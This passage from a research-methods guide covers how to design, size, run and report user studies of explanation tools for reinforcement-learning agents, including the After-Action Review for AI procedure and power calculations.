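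With this order, everyone is more tired during the prediction task than during the fault task. This may lower everyone's prediction scores, but it does little harm to the comparison between groups. Shuffling the clips for each participant keeps the same faults from always appearing when people are tired, and researchers can compare the first 20 clips with the last 20 to see whether performance declined. Some studies need a fixed order, however. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed everyone the unusual apartments last, because people trust a model less once they have seen it make a mistake. A study of trust may need to show the agent's worst failure last for the same reason.

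Testing a second tool would add about half an hour for another round of training, clips and ratings. Shortening the tasks to keep within the hour would leave each person with too few faults for a useful score. Even in the two-hour sessions that Khanna and colleagues ran, people found fewer than a quarter of the faults on average, which the researchers attribute partly to the time limit.

Attention checks belong inside the tasks, where people's attention drifts. The goal identification study tested comprehension at the start and again before each tool's questions, but such tests cannot show whether people stay attentive afterwards. In a driving study, one or two clips could show the car hitting a wall, and anyone who calls them normal is probably not watching. Checks and exclusions must apply equally to all groups, unlike the rule in Huber and colleagues' Pacman study that removed people who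 never looked at the explanations. It is safest to analyse everyone assigned to a group, then repeat the analysis without those who failed the checks.

Thinking aloud can change how people do a task, so it is more useful before the main study than during it. Dodge and colleagues had people think aloud over paper prototypes, one at a time, and used what they learned to build the interactive version for their next study.

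The software should record what each person opened and for how long, every answer and change of answer, and the order of the clips. Khanna and colleagues could reconstruct from their click log how one participant had worked through the branches of an agent's search tree, looking deeper wherever something seemed wrong. Total time is harder to interpret. Gyevnar and Towers call it very noisy, and *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* found a correlation of only 0.325 between people's total time and their accuracy.

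### After-Action Review for AI

Most studies explain how a tool works and leave participants to decide how to search. After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI) gives them a procedure. Dodge and colleagues adapted it from a debriefing method that the US Army devised in the 1970s to review soldiers' training. The AI version has seven steps:

1. The facilitator explains the rules of the assessment and the setting.
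2. The facilitator explains what the agent is trying to achieve.
3. The participant says what should happen in the next few rounds.
4. The participant watches those rounds and describes what happened.
5. The participant says why it happened, and then sees the agent's explanation.
6. The participant says whether they would let the agent make such decisions for them, and what they would change.
7. At the end, the participant sums up what they learned about the agent in a questionnaire.

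Steps 3 to 6 repeat (after every three decisions in the original version). People commit to an expectation and their own account before they read the explanation. The third apartment experiment had a similar feature, and the formula did no harm in that experiment.

Dodge and colleagues tried the procedure in two qualitative studies with an agent that played a strategy game. Participants said it helped them organise their thoughts and think logically about the agent. With the model-based explanations, they could also show that some of the agent's predictions were false. Neither study had a group that worked without the procedure, so the studies couldn't show whether it improved participants' assessments.

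Khanna and colleagues then ran that comparison with 65 people who had at least ten hours' experience of strategy games but had never taken a class in AI. They assigned 33 to the procedure and 32 to search in their own way. Each session was a video call with one to seven participants and included a tutorial of 30 to 40 minutes. Everyone watched the same game, stopped at the same two decisions, and saw the same diagram of the futures the agent had considered.

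The diagram contained ten known errors of kinds that the agent made by itself, such as predicting that a damaged base would regain health, which the rules do not allow. The researchers exaggerated some of the errors after pilot participants rarely found the subtler ones. They also cut the diagram down to a part containing all ten, so that everyone started from the same material. This made the comparison fairer, but it also made the search easier than it would be in practice.

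| Average per person | With AAR/AI | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the known errors found | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Share of reports that matched a known error | 17.9% | 11.6% |

People who followed the procedure found about 2.3 of the ten errors on average, about three times as many as the 0.8 found by the others. The paper's claim that they were almost six times as likely to find any particular error comes from an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when read as a ratio of probabilities. Their reports were also more often right (p = 0.046), so they didn't find more errors just by reporting everything.

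It is less clear which part of the procedure helped. The AAR/AI group answered more questions about each decision, had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another, and could label the problems they found. They also spent significantly longer on both decisions, so the extra time alone may explain some of their advantage. A control group that answered the same number of unrelated questions could separate the effect of the structure from that of the extra work. Still, both groups had the same explanations, and a threefold difference in errors found is large compared with the effects most studies attribute to explanations. Researchers who compare two tools should therefore give both groups the same search procedure, so that they don't mistake an effect of the procedure for an effect of the explanations.

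### Developers, end users and crowd workers

Participants should resemble the intended users in the skills the task requires. For a debugging tool, that usually means people who can train an agent and read its code. Developers who built the agent under test know too much about it to represent other users, and they may defend it. Developers from another team are better, if they get the same documentation a new colleague would. Students are easier to find, but those in Amitai and colleagues' study, who had some training in AI, are reasonable stand-ins for beginners and not for engineers with years of practice.

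Some users know the domain but not AI, such as the gamers in the AAR/AI comparison. Khanna and colleagues have in mind people such as a test pilot who must decide when to override an AI-controlled aircraft. Gamers can stand in for the pilot only as experts without training in AI, because gaming doesn't give them experience of being responsible for people's lives.

Crowd workers, whom researchers recruit and pay through websites, can represent members of the public who meet an agent with little preparation. The 70 people in the coffee study were between 19 and 73 years old, a much wider range than university samples usually have. Because the recipes were invented, nobody had useful expertise. Crowd workers cannot represent safety drivers or wind-farm operators, who learn how an agent behaves over months, and they have little to lose if they trust a bad agent. Bonuses for correct decisions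 can restore a little of that risk, provided that mistakes reduce what participants earn. The coffee study offered a bonus for high-quality responses but paid it to everyone.

Researchers can first test whether crowd workers understand a display, then run a smaller study to test whether the intended users benefit from it. If a tool is meant for both developers and passengers, researchers should recruit enough of each to report their results separately, because an average over seven developers and seven passengers doesn't show how either group did.

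### Language models as respondents and as substitutes

Online survey participants can paste the questions into a language model, and a model that operates a browser can fill in the whole form. Traditional attention checks, such as an instruction to choose "strongly agree", offer little protection because a language model can pass them.

The damage done by answers from a language model depends on the tools being compared. If 20% of respondents give answers that the explanation cannot affect, a true standardised difference of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.4, and a two-group study needs about 100 people per group instead of 64. The problem is worse when one tool uses text and the other uses video. A language model can process the text but may not receive the video, so its answers will favour the written explanation regardless of how useful it is to people.

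Researchers can make this harder by placing the evidence in an interactive replay and recording how people move through it. They can also hold some sessions over live video and compare the results. If the tool's effect appears only in the unsupervised sample, researchers have reason to doubt it. Unusually fast or polished answers are weaker evidence, since some people write quickly and well.

Researchers may also use language models openly in place of participants. Rachum and colleagues cite mixed evidence on this. De Bona and colleagues (2024) found that language models could reproduce human conclusions in tests of explanations, but Gao and colleagues (2025) caution that the models do not always reproduce the distribution of human behaviour. Even if simulated participants match the human average, researchers who use them to calculate sample size will recruit too few people if the simulated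 participants vary less than real ones. A model may also have learned about famous games and common programming errors from its training data, while participants have to work them out.

Language models are more useful for testing the materials. They can point out ambiguous instructions before a pilot and attempt the questions without seeing any explanation. If a model does much better than chance from the wording alone, the answer options probably hint at the correct answer, and participants may notice the hints too. Rachum and colleagues likewise treat their benchmark only as a filter until they have compared its results with people's judgments.

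### How many people?

The required sample size depends on the smallest difference that researchers want to detect, which they often express in standard deviations. If people's gains from a tool vary with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a standardised difference of 0.5 is an average gain of 10 points, or one more fault found out of ten. Power is the probability that a study will find a significant result if the difference is real. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, with a two-sided test at the 5% level.

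For a paired comparison, where each person uses both tools, the approximate number of people is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d_z^2} = \frac{7.84}{0.5^2} \approx 31.$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power, and $d_z$ is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. Because researchers must estimate that standard deviation from the same data, the exact answer is slightly higher, at 34. For two separate groups, each group needs

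$$n = \frac{2 \times 7.84}{0.5^2} \approx 63,$$

or 64 after the same adjustment, which makes 128 people in all.

The two calculations do not use the same standard deviation. In the formula for separate groups, the difference $d$ is divided by the spread of people's scores. In the paired formula, $d_z$ uses the spread of their gains. If the scores are equally spread with both tools and a person's two scores have a correlation of $r$, then $d_z = d/\sqrt{2(1-r)}$. For $d = 0.5$, this gives:

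| Correlation between a person's two scores | People for a paired comparison | People for two separate groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 128 |
| 0.2 | 53 | 128 |
| 0.5 | 34 | 128 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 128 |

The familiar figure of 34 therefore corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. Scores based on only a few faults depend heavily on luck, which lowers the correlation, so researchers shouldn't assume a high correlation without evidence from a pilot.

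The plan with four groups needs a number of participants divisible by four, so the sample rises from 34 to 36. If researchers expect to lose 15% of participants to dropouts and technical failures, they need to recruit about 43.

The formula works for any difference, not only 0.5, and it is better to choose one that would matter in use. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, for example, planned their first experiment to detect a difference of $50,000 in how far people departed from the model's predictions. They used a small pilot to estimate the sample they would need. Very small pilots are risky for this purpose. With a pilot of ten people, the true standard deviation could plausibly be 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. Because the required sample grows with the square of the standard deviation, it could be anywhere from half to more than three times the calculated number.

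### What 14 people can establish

In Wu and colleagues' study, 14 participants each used both tools. With that design, a paired test has only about a 41% chance of detecting a true standardised difference of 0.5, and the difference would have to be about 0.8 to reach 80% power. Splitting the same people into two groups of seven would raise the required difference to about 1.6, which is rare for an explanation tool.

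A significant result from such a study is also likely to overstate the benefit. With 14 pairs, a difference is significant only if its observed value is at least 0.58. If the true value is 0.5, every significant result in the tool's favour will overstate it. This is one reason larger replications often find a smaller benefit.

Small studies are much better at finding problems with a tool. If a fifth of users would be unable to edit an observation, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 14 participants will have that problem. For a problem that affects one user in ten, the chance is 77%. A small study can also show that something is possible. For example, the 27 unplanned faults that developers reported with LangXRL are real regardless of how many developers took part. But even if all 14 participants had completed a task, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19%. A study of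 this size is therefore poorly suited to ranking a tool against a competitor, though it works well for improving the tool and choosing the measures for a larger study.

### Before and after the data

Preregistration means publishing a dated copy of the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues registered the prediction that people would follow a clear, simple model more closely than a complex black box. They found no support for it in three experiments and reported all three results. They also registered a prediction about the model's large errors, at first only that the groups would differ in how they responded to them. After the clear model proved harmful in the first experiment, they predicted that specific harm for the second and found it again. The second result is therefore much stronger evidence than a surprising pattern found in one set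 of data.

The plan for a study of an explanation tool should name the main outcome, the known faults, how close a mark must be to a fault to count as correct, the rules for excluding people and the sample size. The decision about when to end recruitment affects the risk of a false positive. If researchers test their data five times as the sample grows and stop at the first significant result, a tool with no effect has about a 14% chance of appearing to help or harm, instead of 5%.

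An ethics board should approve the study before recruitment starts. Telling people about planted faults in advance may spoil the test, so researchers can say in the consent form that they will withhold some details until the end. They should warn people who will see simulated crashes. The form should also explain what the software and any video call will record. Screening by self-report can fail. In the AAR/AI comparison, a 17-year-old got into a study for adults by claiming to be old enough and gave their real age only in the questionnaire.

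Before the debriefing, researchers can ask participants what they think the study was about and which tool they think the researchers built. People who guess correctly may have wanted to help, so researchers should analyze their ratings separately. The researchers then explain which faults they planted, why they hid them, and that missing some was normal. They should also correct any false beliefs about real products. For example, someone who watched an altered agent accelerate towards a pedestrian might think that a company's car does this. If the researchers concealed something important, participants should be able to withdraw their data once they know.

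Other researchers need a study's materials to check or repeat it. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* shares videos of its agents, their network weights, the code for the goals and explanations, and anonymised answers. A fault-detection study should also share the replays, the answer key, the tutorial and each person's individual judgements. With those, a reader of the LangXRL paper could have resolved the impossible percentages, counted the false alarms and checked how many of the seven developers did better with the new tool.
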